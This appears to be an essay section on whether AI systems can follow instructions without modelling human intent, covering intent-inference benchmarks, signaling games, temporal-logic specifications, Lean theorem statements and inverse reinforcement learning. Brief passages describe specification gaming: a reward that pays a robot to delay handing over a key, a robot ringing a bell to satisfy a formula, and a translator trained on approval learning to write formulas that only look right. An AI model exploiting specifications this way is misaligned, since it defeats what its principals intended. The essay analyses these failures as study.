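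Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed the problems to have ambiguous or incomplete instructions, so these figures don't estimate how much a ban on intent inference would reduce performance in ordinary use. As an illustration, if one request in ten were like those in the gridworld and both systems handled the other nine perfectly, the literal reader's average recall would be about 95%, against nearly 100% for CLIPS. If half of all requests were like that, the figures would be 77% and about 99%.

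Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also limited the gridworld players to one instruction, because more information would have made the goal trivial to infer. That was reasonable for a test of inference, but it ruled out the most obvious way to help a robot that takes instructions literally, which is to tell it more. Some household problems allowed several instructions, but the later ones mostly asked for more things, such as bowls after plates, rather than clarifying earlier instructions.

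The comparison also calls for caution because the people in these problems spoke as if to a cooperative listener who would work out what they meant. The literal reader that takes the match requiring the least effort is in effect following a rule, much like "take the nearest", and this rule added 0.07 to both precision and recall. But a convention is a rule that both sides follow. A requester who knew the rule could have said "the red key by the window" whenever the key requiring the least effort was the wrong one. The test shows how a literal machine handles sentences intended for a pragmatic one, which fairly represents an untrained user but not someone who has learned how the machine works.

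CLIPS also had few goals to consider: four gems in the gridworld and between six and twelve goals in each household scenario. It checks every combination of goal, plan and command, which soon becomes impossible as the number of goals grows. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does not restrict goals to a fixed list. If someone says they want a quick Italian dinner and puts water on to boil, the robot considers pasta and rice, judges pasta more likely and fetches it. It asks a question only if it expects the answer to be worth the interruption. Ghose and colleagues report that the method's predictions were more stable and that it made significantly fewer mistakes than the methods they compared it with.

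Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that accepts pictures. It scored 0.39 and 0.37 in the gridworld, below the literal readers, and often misread the board. The result is too old to be evidence about current models.

### A larger test of the same idea

*HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2023) separates the kinds of ambiguity more carefully, into four levels. The benchmark contains 10,000 text-only episodes set in households that typically have more than 200 movable objects. In each episode, a simulated person does part of a chore and then asks a robot for help. At level 1, the robot can understand the request from the words alone. At level 2, it must also infer the person's goal, and at level 3, it must consider why the person chose those words and not others. At level 4, reasoning cannot resolve the ambiguity, so the robot would have to gather more information.

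When people played the robot's role and could see all the objects, they succeeded in 92%, 80%, 36% and 16% of episodes at the four levels. Wan and colleagues also tried a simple program that does not model goals. It finds the objects that fit the request and picks one of the same kind as those the person has been handling. It succeeded in 95%, 28%, 12% and 18% of episodes. The program did about as well as people at level 1, where there was nothing to infer, and at level 4, where inference could not resolve the ambiguity, but it did much worse at levels 2 and 3. The comparison is rough, because people attempted only 25 episodes per level and the program received the exact logical form of each request.

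Level 3 may be harder than real conversation. The simulated speakers chose their words through ten rounds of reasoning about a listener who was reasoning about them, and they assumed the listener already knew their goal. Few people plan a simple request, such as asking for a plate, this carefully. Wan and colleagues later released a second version that left out many of the unsolvable episodes, but people still succeeded in only 40% of level 3 cases when the person's surroundings were partly hidden from view.

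*Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses HandMeThat to test FISER, a system that first works out which task the person has in mind and then plans the robot's actions. FISER succeeded in 64.5% of test episodes on average and did better than networks trained to go straight from the situation to actions. The result favours making the inference an explicit step, but the experiment does not directly test whether modelling the requester helps, because a network that goes straight to actions may still infer goals internally, and FISER's training also included labels for the intended tasks.

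More recent models still have difficulty choosing among possible intentions. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, the largest of them GPT-5, on 400 episodes from the second version. It compared FISER's reasoning steps with a method that gave the model a written description and a generated picture of each of the person's actions. None of the sixteen comparisons showed a significant difference. Success depended mainly on how capable the model was and how hard the ambiguity was to resolve. The text already listed every relevant object, so more description of the scene could not reveal the person's intention.

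### Does language itself require mindreading?

A good score on such tests shows that intent inference is useful. Some arguments go further and hold that a system cannot follow instructions without it. One of them comes from the study of language:

1. The conventional meaning of an ordinary instruction often fits several tasks.
2. A listener can pick out the right task only by working out what the speaker intended.
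3. Working out what a speaker intended is a form of goal inference, and so of modelling the speaker's mind.
4. Therefore a system that follows ordinary instructions must model the minds of the people who give them.

Wan, Wu and colleagues support the premise about conventional meaning by citing the philosopher Paul Grice, as well as Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, who studied how people communicate more than their words encode. Speakers leave things out because they assume that listeners already know a good deal and because precision takes effort. For example, a woman putting books into a box says, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" She doesn't mention a book, but anyone who had watched her would bring one.

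The premise is right about how people usually talk, but an instruction can leave a great deal unsaid and still fit only one thing in the room. Wan, Wu and colleagues themselves mention an earlier robot system, SayCan, that could respond to a request for something to clean up a spilled drink. The sponge was the only cleaning tool available, so the request could only mean the sponge. Speakers can also be more specific. The woman could have asked for "the book on the left-hand cushion", and she might well do so after the robot has brought her the wrong things.

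The premise that only intentions can fill the gap is more doubtful, because some of what looks like mindreading may be convention. Literally, "Can you pass the salt?" is a question about the listener's ability. In Grice's tradition, the listener reasons that the speaker can hardly want to know that and must be asking for the salt. Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone argue in *Imagination and Convention* that the rules of language explain far more of how we understand such requests than Grice supposed. On their view, English has a convention for making requests in this form. If so, a robot that can't model minds could store that convention along with the meaning of "salt".

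Clara Andrés-Roqueta and Napoleon Katsos, who study language in autistic children, distinguish pragmatic tasks that require only vocabulary, grammar and a grasp of conversational norms from those that also require theory of mind. If they are right, calling a task "pragmatic" doesn't establish whether a robot needs theory of mind to do it. A robot might learn that "some of the keys" usually means "not all of them" without considering what anyone believes.

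But neither point helps much with the red keys, because no rule of English determines which of three red keys "the red key" refers to. If convention allows several readings, the robot still needs evidence of which one the speaker means, or a rule they have both agreed on for choosing.

Habits can provide some of that evidence without any estimate of a goal. A robot that brought more of whatever the woman had been handling would correctly bring her a book. But in another episode of HandMeThat, a person takes fruit from the refrigerator, puts it on the countertop and asks for "that one on the table", meaning the knife. The same rule would lead the robot to look for more food.

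A robot could also learn that people who put fruit on a counter often reach for a knife next, and this would still count as predicting behaviour. But it would need separate rules for wrapping presents and repotting plants. HandMeThat can generate more than 300,000 different tasks, so a variable representing the person's goal would replace a great many rules, though a system with enough examples may not need one.

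In the second version of the benchmark, Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum trained a network to imitate successful robots, and it succeeded in 16.4% of level 3 episodes. Its success rate rose to 22.4% when they also gave it the person's overall goal, and to 28.0% when they gave it the exact part of the goal that the person wanted help with. So information about goals helps with ambiguous requests, but a network that has it can still fail most of the time.

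The premise that working out an intention means modelling a mind follows from the definition of a mind-blind system. Because the other premises have weaknesses, the argument establishes only that a system needs intent inference if people speak to it as they would to a human helper, their words could describe several tasks, and neither the surroundings nor a shared rule settles which task they want. These conditions are common in kitchens and offices but much rarer at a vending machine, where nobody expects the machine to infer what they mean.

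### How many bits does a useful system need?

The other argument that intent inference is necessary is based on information, and it applies even to people who never speak to the system in ordinary language. One critic of the 2019 proposal to avoid human models argued roughly that an AI could do an enormous number of things, but people want only a few of them, and each bit of information about what they want halves the possibilities. On this view, the most useful AI systems will obtain the most bits, interpret them correctly and behave sensibly about whatever remains uncertain. But a system with a good idea of what people want must understand them very well. It can therefore model them, perhaps only implicitly, which brings back all the dangers that avoiding human models was supposed to prevent.

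If all options are equally likely, choosing one of 200 household objects takes about 7.6 bits of information, choosing one of 300,000 tasks takes about 18.2, and choosing a transit plan with a thousand independent yes-or-no decisions takes 1,000. A general instruction to prefer low-impact actions supplies rather few bits by comparison. The critic added that a system must not infer too much from those bits. An AI that took the preference for low impact as a complete description of what people want would probably never do anything.

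Useful systems clearly need a lot of information about what people want, but it is questionable whether they must also model the people it came from. A 3D printer that receives a one-megabyte file gets about eight million bits, enough to single out one shape from a vast number. It may then print exactly what its owner wanted. But it does not represent whether the object is a doorstop or a birthday present, and it could not use the file to predict what the owner will want tomorrow. The designer had already turned what the owner wanted into a shape, so the printer only had to follow the file.

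If the requester supplies all the bits needed to specify a task, the system can carry it out without modelling their mind, as a printer does. If they supply ten bits and the task needs a thousand, the other 990 must come from another source. Some can come from a design-time model, as defaults such as "do not break anything on the way". The system starts inferring intent when it adjusts the missing bits to what it thinks this particular requester wants.

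The critic was using "human models" in the broad sense of *Thoughts on Human Models*. The argument is much stronger in that sense, because both the defaults and the requester's instructions contain information about human preferences. Even the printer's file might, for instance if it describes a chair that fits the human back. But a printer cannot use that information for anything else, while a more general AI might.

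Learning also makes it more plausible that an assistant given complete specifications would come to model the person who wrote them. Suppose an assistant receives a thousand such specifications from the same person, and its training rewards it for anticipating the next one. The easiest way to predict them may be to learn what that person likes, so the assistant could end up with a run-time model of the person even though it never had to guess at any single task. An assistant that only carries out each specification and then deletes it has no such incentive. Specifications therefore lead to a model of the person only if the system keeps them and benefits from finding the pattern in them.

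The critic thought that many proposals for safe AI, including impact measures, AIs that can be safely interrupted and AIs confined to a box, only appear to do without human models. They explain how a system might avoid doing harm, but not how it would do anything useful, and for that it would need to model people. The critic allowed one possible exception, an AI that serves as a tool and works from a formal specification, in which a person writes down the bits directly in a language with fixed rules. The critic still expected such tools to have an upper limit on their usefulness, and compared today's largely rule-based voice assistants with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

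That limit probably depends on the task. A mathematician can state a theorem completely, and a computer can check the proof without any information about why anyone wanted it. To specify a transit system as completely, someone would have to decide in advance how many minutes a cheaper line may add to an elderly passenger's walk, and settle every other trade-off the AI might meet.

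## Fixed conventions and formal task languages

A transit planner who wanted to settle every trade-off in advance would have to write the answers in a language that the machine reads the same way. This is possible if both follow a convention, which is a fixed mapping from signals to tasks. The machine can then act on a signal without considering what anyone had in mind. But somebody has to set up the mapping, and people usually do that by talking, which already relies on other conventions.

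### Learning a code from nothing

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a game that isolates the problem. A sender sees the state of the world and picks one of several signals that have no meaning yet. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an action. Both win if the action suits the state and lose otherwise.

Suppose a requester needs either the red key or the blue key each morning, with equal probability, and can press one of two unmarked buttons, A and B. The robot then hands over a key. Two codes work perfectly, A for red and B for blue or the reverse, and nothing in the setup favours either.

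In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues studied players with almost no intelligence. One of the group, the philosopher Brian Skyrms, had already tried out such players in simulations. The requester has one urn for each key, red and blue, and each urn starts with a ball marked A and a ball marked B. The robot has one urn for each button, A and B, and each starts with a red ball and a blue ball. A requester who needs the blue key draws a ball from the blue urn and presses the button marked on it. The robot draws a ball from that button's urn and hands over the key of that colour. Both put their balls back, and if the key was right, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from. If the key was wrong, they add nothing.

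Suppose the requester needs blue on the first morning, presses A and gets blue. The requester's blue urn now holds two A balls and one B, and the robot's urn for A holds two blue balls and one red. The next time the requester needs blue, the pair will succeed with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 61%. If the requester needs red, the probability is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2, or 42%. The average has risen only from 50% to about 51%, but A is now a worse signal for red than B, so B will succeed more often when the requester needs red and will gain more balls.

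Argiento and colleagues proved that this process leads to a perfect code. With probability 1, the share of successful rounds approaches 100%, and each of the two codes emerges half the time.

Like the vending machine, the robot responds only to the button. Its urns are a lookup table that it filled in by trial and error, which a mind-blind system can have. They might still look like a model of the requester, because if the urn for A held nine blue balls and one red, the robot would act as if the requester were 90% likely to want blue.

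### When the learners get stuck

The urns are less reliable with more than two states. Barrett (2006) investigated these larger games in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, and Barrett and Zollman (2008) give the failure rates in *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*. They ran each game 1,000 times, for a million rounds each time, and counted a run as a failure if the players were still succeeding less than 80% of the time. The failure rate was 9.6% with three states and three signals, 21.9% with four of each, and 59.4% with eight.

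The failed runs still did better than chance. In the three-state game they typically reached a success rate of about two thirds, by settling on a code that uses the same signal for two of the states. For example, if the keys are red, blue and green, the requester might press A for both red and blue, and either B or C for green. The robot responds to A with red or blue at random, and to B or C with green. Requests for red or blue then succeed half the time, and requests for green always succeed.

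Neither player can improve on this code by changing strategy alone. If the requester started pressing A for red, B for blue and C for green, the robot would still respond to B with green, so blue requests would always fail and the success rate would drop from 2/3 to 1/2. Identifying one of the three keys takes 1.58 bits of information, but this code supplies only 0.92. The requester knows which key they want and has enough buttons to specify it, but two of the buttons mean the same key.

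Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, extended the analysis to any number of states and signals. They proved that success tends to improve on average, but that the players can end up with any of many imperfect codes, including ones in which several signals share a meaning or several states share a signal.

A slightly better learner avoids much of this. When Barrett and Zollman added two balls for each success and removed one for each failure, the share of eight-state runs that reached the highest band of success rose from 40.6% to 88.8%. Rules that let old experience fade also helped, because early partial successes no longer kept a bad code going. Learning is harder when some requests are more common than others. If the requester wants the red key nine mornings out of ten, a robot that always brings it will be right just as often, and the basic rule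 makes no adjustment when it fails.

### What Lewis thought a convention needs

Lewis himself thought conventions required much more than this. In his analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a social convention is a regularity in how people behave when they need to coordinate. Each person follows it because they expect the others to, and prefers to follow it if the others do. Everybody also knows this, knows that everybody else knows it, and so on. So a convention, on his account, depends on beliefs about other people's beliefs, which a mind-blind system does not have.

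The urns show that two players can follow a code without any such expectations. In practice, the robot may be the only one without them. A requester who presses A expects to get the blue key, while the robot expects nothing. Lewis might not have called this a convention, but it is enough to give the robot a task.

The robot loses the ability to notice that the code has changed. Suppose its urn for A holds 999 blue balls and one red, and a new requester arrives who uses the opposite code and never changes it. Under the basic rule, the robot would need about 8,500 presses of A, on average, before it was as likely to hand over red as blue. A person who understood that the newcomer had the buttons reversed might need two presses.

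More sophisticated learners can have the same problem. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, studied agents for Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and serve meals together. Agents that have trained only with each other pick up arbitrary habits. An agent might get used to partners who bring onions from the right, for example, and play badly when a human brings them from the left. Sarkar and colleagues generated a series of conventions, each of which worked well when both players followed it but badly with players who followed the earlier ones. An agent they then trained on the whole collection adapted to human partners and surpassed human-level performance with them.

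Such an agent has to respond to its partner's habits, which it could do by predicting the partner's behaviour. But both players already have the goal of serving meals, so the result is not evidence that a system can discover an unknown task this way.

Designers of real machines rarely need to let a code evolve. Argiento and colleagues point out that players who can confer will agree on a code, and that even if they can't confer, one player can pick a code and stick to it until the other conforms. With machines, the human usually conforms, by learning from a manual the code that the designers have fixed.

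### One robot task in temporal logic

A code with one button per task can express only as many tasks as it has buttons. Formal languages avoid this limit by combining a few symbols according to fixed rules, so a person who knows the rules can express tasks that nobody has expressed before. One such language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which engineers use to specify how software and robots should behave over time.

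Suppose the requester says, "Bring me the red key, and don't go into the workshop." An engineer first picks one of the keys, say the one with tag 17, and defines two basic facts that the robot can check at every moment: *d*, that key 17 is in the requester's hand, and *w*, that the robot is in the workshop. The instruction then becomes

F *d* ∧ G ¬*w*

F means "at some point", G means "at every point", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". LTL's rules apply these symbols to a complete run, the sequence of states that the robot and its surroundings pass through. F *d* is true of a run if *d* holds in at least one state, and G ¬*w* is true if *w* holds in none. The whole formula is true if both are.

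Once someone has defined *d* and *w*, every possible run either satisfies the formula or does not. In this sense the formula has exactly one meaning, even though it lets the robot walk down either side of the hall. A planner can search for a run that satisfies the formula without information about who wrote it or why.

But it may be the wrong formula. Perhaps the requester was only worried that the robot would get sawdust on the key, and would be glad for it to sweep the workshop afterwards. In that case they wanted

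¬*w* U *d*

where U means "until". A formula *p* U *q* is true if *q* holds at some point and *p* holds at every point before it. The two formulas agree about most runs but not all:

| What the robot does | F *d* ∧ G ¬*w* | ¬*w* U *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Brings the key through the hall and stays there | True | True |
| Brings the key through the workshop | False | False |
| Brings the key through the hall, then enters the workshop | False | True |
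| Never moves | False | False |

Both formulas are precise, but neither shows which one the requester meant. Both also allow the robot to deliver the key next year, or to hand it over and immediately take it back. People rarely think to rule these things out because they assume a helper won't do them. The definitions of the basic facts can be wrong too. If *d* meant "key 17 is within 30 centimetres of the requester's hand", the robot could satisfy it by dropping the key on the floor beside their chair.

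The LTL operator U is stricter than the English word "until". If *b* means that a bell is ringing, "stay out of the workshop until the bell rings" seems to translate as ¬*w* U *b*. But the English instruction leaves open whether the bell will ever ring, while the formula is false unless it does. A robot that can reach the bell would therefore have a reason to ring it.

### People write and read formulas badly

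Mistakes about "until" appear in studies of LTL's users. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman and colleagues (2022) tested researchers and students in several rounds over two years, asking them to translate English into LTL, translate LTL into English, and decide whether particular runs satisfied particular formulas. Participants made the most errors when translating English into LTL, which is the skill a requester most needs. Some added an unnecessary F *y* to the formula *x* U *y*, apparently because they did not realise that U already guarantees *y*. The longer formula means the same thing, so the answer counts as correct, but it suggests that the person would make a real mistake elsewhere. In one round, participants had to work without the software they normally used to check the meaning of formulas, so they might have done better with it.

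Reading a finished formula is no easier. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu and colleagues (2023) tested how well 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods, could interpret signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that adds numerical quantities and time limits. Participants saw sets of constraints for an agent playing capture-the-flag on a grid and judged whether the constraints would keep the agent safe and let it complete its task. They were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to judge specifications valid, which made them more accurate on valid specifications than on invalid ones. They were about equally confident whether right or wrong, and the experts were particularly overconfident. Siu and colleagues conclude that people do not find these specifications inherently easy to interpret, contrary to a common belief among researchers who use them.

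One attraction of a formal specification is that a human can inspect it before a machine acts on it. If people readily approve bad formulas, reading them is a weak safety check. Showing the requester a preview of what the robot would do, instead of the formula, may catch more errors.

Simpler languages do not remove the problem. Many smart homes use trigger-action rules of the form "if this happens, do that". In *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* (2015), Justin Huang and Maya Cakmak distinguished triggers that are events, such as rain starting, from triggers that are states, such as rain falling. They also distinguished actions that end at once from actions that continue, such as keeping a light on. In two studies, people interpreted the same rules differently and made errors when writing rules to produce a given behaviour. With a rule such as "If it is raining,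 close the windows", some people would expect the windows to open again when the rain stops, and others would be annoyed if they did.

Experts also make mistakes when they specify a task with numbers. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function that gives the system points, and the system learns to collect as many as it can. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Serena Booth and colleagues watched experts design reward functions. The experts typically judged how good each situation was on its own, although the system maximises the total over time. As a result, they wrote rewards that did not specify the intended task.

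For example, a designer might give a robot 10 points for handing over the key, which ends the task, and 1 point for each second it holds the key, since holding it is a sign of progress. If the robot has 100 seconds, it scores highest by holding the key for 99 seconds and handing it over in the last. Each number looks sensible, but together they reward the robot for keeping the requester waiting. Booth and colleagues also found that experts tuned their rewards to suit one learning algorithm, so a reward that seemed right in testing could fail with another algorithm.

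### A theorem as a task

Formal specification has worked best in mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers normally do the checking because there are so many steps. In Lean, a language for such proofs, a mathematician writes a statement, and any person or program may then try to prove it. The task is to produce a text that the checker accepts as a proof of that statement.

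The best example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, but the statement it proves takes only one. In words, the statement is that if zeta of a complex number *s* is zero, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is ½.

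The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the proof and the statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof, including two that are formally proved never to accept a false one. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) separately reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

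None of those checks could establish that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis, so the Lean and Mathlib communities relied on people for that. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts in Lean and in number theory had carefully examined it. The communities put it in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was identical to it. Because machines handled the 17 million lines, people had to vouch only for the meaning of a short statement.

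Even a one-line formal statement can contain a mistake. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll report in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) that Loeffler's first version of the Riemann hypothesis did not exclude *s* = 1. Zeta has no value at 1, because it grows without limit nearby. But every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so the formal version of zeta gets an accidental value there. The mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if this value had been 0, *s* = 1 would have been a counterexample, and the "Riemann hypothesis" in Lean would have been trivially false.

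Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* (2026) explains that the value is about −0.977, so the first version happened to be equivalent to the corrected one. The other exception, for negative even numbers, is necessary because zeta is zero at −2 and the statement would be false without it. The release also contained statements about a wider family of functions. Some of these were worded for the release instead of taken from Mathlib, so they had not been through the same long scrutiny.

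A formal statement has one meaning only if both sides also use the same definitions. When other people at Anthropic posted a much shorter version of the proof on November 25, they used the same wording but a different version of Mathlib. According to Artificial Wasteland, a comparison found that the main definitions were the same but some lower-level ones were not, and nobody had formally checked that the two versions were equivalent. The difference is unlikely to matter here.

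A formal statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous than a false one, because a prover can prove it and report success. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of a false one, an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers, without excluding zero. Because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, no proof of that statement will ever compile, and someone will eventually notice the mistake. With robots too, the planner fails to find a run if a formula is impossible, but the robot carries out a formula that is too weak.

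Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because its terms already have agreed definitions. Even so, stating a problem formally can take a lot of work. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. Mathematicians can share that work, since everybody working on the problem can use the same good definition. Somebody who wants a key fetched would have to do the work for a task they may never repeat.

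### Who writes the formula?

Most people will not learn temporal logic to give a robot a task, but a language model could translate their ordinary requests into formulas for a separate planner to carry out. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Wang, Sundarsingh and colleagues, 2025) describes one such translator for robot instructions. The translator builds an LTL formula step by step by asking a language model a series of questions. It uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to estimate how uncertain each answer is, and requests help when the uncertainty is too high. The user can set a target for how often the translations should be correct.

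This kind of guarantee covers instructions like those the designers used to calibrate the system. It also requires a standard for correct translation, and an instruction that fits several tasks may have no single correct formula.

When three red keys are in reach, a translator can handle "bring me the red key" in several ways. It can write F (*d*₁₇ ∨ *d*₁₈ ∨ *d*₁₉), where ∨ means "or" and each *d* stands for the delivery of one key. This is a faithful literal interpretation, and the planner will fetch whichever key is easiest to reach. The translator can also apply an agreed rule, such as always choosing the nearest key, or ask the requester which key they mean. Or it can consider which door the requester is heading for and write F *d*₁₇.

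The first two need no model of the requester's mind, and asking doesn't have to involve one either. In the last case, the planner still doesn't model the requester's mind, but the translator does, so the system as a whole has inferred the requester's goal. Separating the two may still be useful, because the planner, which might be the more powerful part, receives only a formula, and people can examine that formula. But they would have to read it more accurately than the participants in the capture-the-flag study did. If developers trained the translator on people's approval, it might also learn to write formulas that merely look right, the kind of failure that worried Kumar and Garrabrant.

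Mathematics offers some evidence about how well AI-written formal statements match the papers they accompany. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of these, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, so these are not exactly translation errors. But a reader who knew only that a paper came with machine-checked code could easily assume that its main theorem had been checked.

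Sometimes nobody has read the statement closely. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The definitions needed to state it take up about 5,600 lines in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the theorem's exceptional cases, and argues that the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable for a theorem that mathematicians already believed, because most mistakes in the definitions would have made it false. A household request lacks this safeguard because a robot can usually carry out the wrong task as easily as the right one.

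A translator also has to cope with how people prefer to talk. In *"Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!"* (2018), Tom Williams and colleagues studied indirect requests such as "I could use the red key", which a strictly literal listener might take as a statement of fact. They compared a robot that understood such requests with one that needed direct commands. People kept making indirect requests to the second robot, even though its failures gave them the chance to learn that direct commands would work better. They did so especially in settings with strong social conventions, such as ordering a meal.

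Designers could add the most common indirect requests, such as "Can you pass the salt?", to a robot's lookup table as conventions, but this would not help when someone rattles a door handle and says, "It's locked."

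## Demonstrations and what they leave open

People who find a task hard to describe, in English or in temporal logic, can often show it instead. Suppose a robot watches a requester take the red key from its hook, carry it down the hall and unlock the left-hand door. The robot records a list of pairs, (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on, each giving a situation and what the requester did in it. It can learn from this list in two ways.

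One method is behavioural cloning, which copies the mapping from situations to actions. The robot adjusts a policy π(a | s), a rule that gives every action a probability in every situation, to maximise Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ), which makes the recorded actions as likely as possible. The robot then does what the policy predicts the requester would do. Of the five grades, this is behaviour prediction. Unless a network develops a goal variable during training, nothing in the robot represents what the key is for, so a mind-blind system may learn this way.

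A robot can also learn from demonstrations through inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The robot looks for a reward function R(s, a), which scores each action in each situation, that would give the requester's actions a high total score. It then plans its own actions to score well. Because the robot has inferred a goal, it can adapt if a locksmith swaps the locks, which a robot that only copies may fail to do.

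A mind-blind system may contain a reward inferred from demonstrations if engineers infer it from recordings of people other than the requester and fix it before selling the robot, because the reward is then a design-time model. But if the requester demonstrates the task to the robot, the inferred reward is an estimate of the requester's goal, which the definition rules out.

### One behaviour, many goals

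Many rewards fit the same behaviour. The requester with the red key may want the left-hand door open, or want that particular key in that particular lock, or just want to stand by the door. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that a reward of zero everywhere fits whatever the demonstrator does, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell worked out the whole set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and the set is large.

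Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best. More demonstrations can remove much of the rest. If the locks have changed and the requester now takes a different key to the left-hand door, they evidently cared about the door and not the red key. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that, for people who follow a version of the softmax model, demonstrations in sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant, and so do demonstrations by people who discount future rewards at two different rates.

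These results assume that people pursue their goals well, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's competence, biases and mistakes. An explanation of a policy π is any pair (R, p) for which p(R) = π. To separate this problem from ignorance of the person's behaviour, they suppose that the robot already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

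Even then, any reward at all can explain the behaviour. The proof takes one line. For any R, choose the planner that ignores its input and always produces π. Here are four explanations of the requester's behaviour:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Getting through the left-hand door with little effort | Fairly competent, with ordinary human biases |
| Zero everywhere | Produces this behaviour whatever the reward is |
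| 1 for each thing the requester does, 0 for anything else | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for each thing the requester does, 0 for anything else | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

All four explanations predict the same actions. Scientists normally choose the simplest explanation, so Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether that would help to choose between these. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Any explanation of the behaviour contains enough information to reproduce π, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. But each of the three silly explanations consists of π and a few extra lines of code, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

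Choosing the simplest explanation of a requester's behaviour doesn't even settle whether they like or dislike an outcome. A program that models the requester needs only a few more lines to reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner reverse it back. The explanation that someone wants to get through the door and plans well is therefore about as simple as the explanation that they want to stay out and always plan against that aim. The proofs require a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, since a language could be designed to favour the sensible explanation.

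Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the silly ones because it has to specify every bias exactly. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include that difference. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational. Even if this argument fails, the problem with the sign remains.

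The usual remedy, assuming that people are roughly rational, can go badly wrong when their mistakes are systematic. Suppose the requester walks to the door through the workshop every morning, which takes 5 units of effort, although the hall takes only 4. The robot initially assigns equal probability to the requester being indifferent to the workshop and to their enjoying it enough to offset 2 units of effort. Under the softmax model with β = 1, an indifferent person takes the workshop route with probability 0.27, and a person who enjoys it does so with probability 0.73. After five mornings, the odds favour enjoyment by about 148 to 1, so the robot assigns it a probability above 99%. But the requester may be indifferent to the workshop and walk through it only because nobody has told them that the hall is open.

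To avoid such errors, a robot needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. It cannot learn these from observation alone. People judge each other's motives fairly consistently, so they must share some such assumptions, and designers can build some into a machine. For a robot that fetches keys, it may be enough to assume that people usually want to go through the doors they unlock, but nobody has listed the assumptions needed for a transit system.

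### Copying has an ambiguity of its own

Behavioural cloning avoids this problem because it doesn't try to infer a reward. The robot in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, which knows what the person would do in every situation, could copy that person perfectly without any idea of what they want. But real demonstrations cover only a few situations, and many policies that act the same way in those situations act differently in others.

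*CIVIL* (2025), which describes a method for teaching robots visually, gives the example of a person showing a robot how to make coffee. During training, the cup always stands next to a bowl. Suppose the bowl is always 20 centimetres to the right. "Reach for the cup" and "reach 20 centimetres to the left of the bowl" then both fit every demonstration. If someone later moves the bowl 30 centimetres further away, a robot that learned the rule about the bowl will miss the cup by 30 centimetres.

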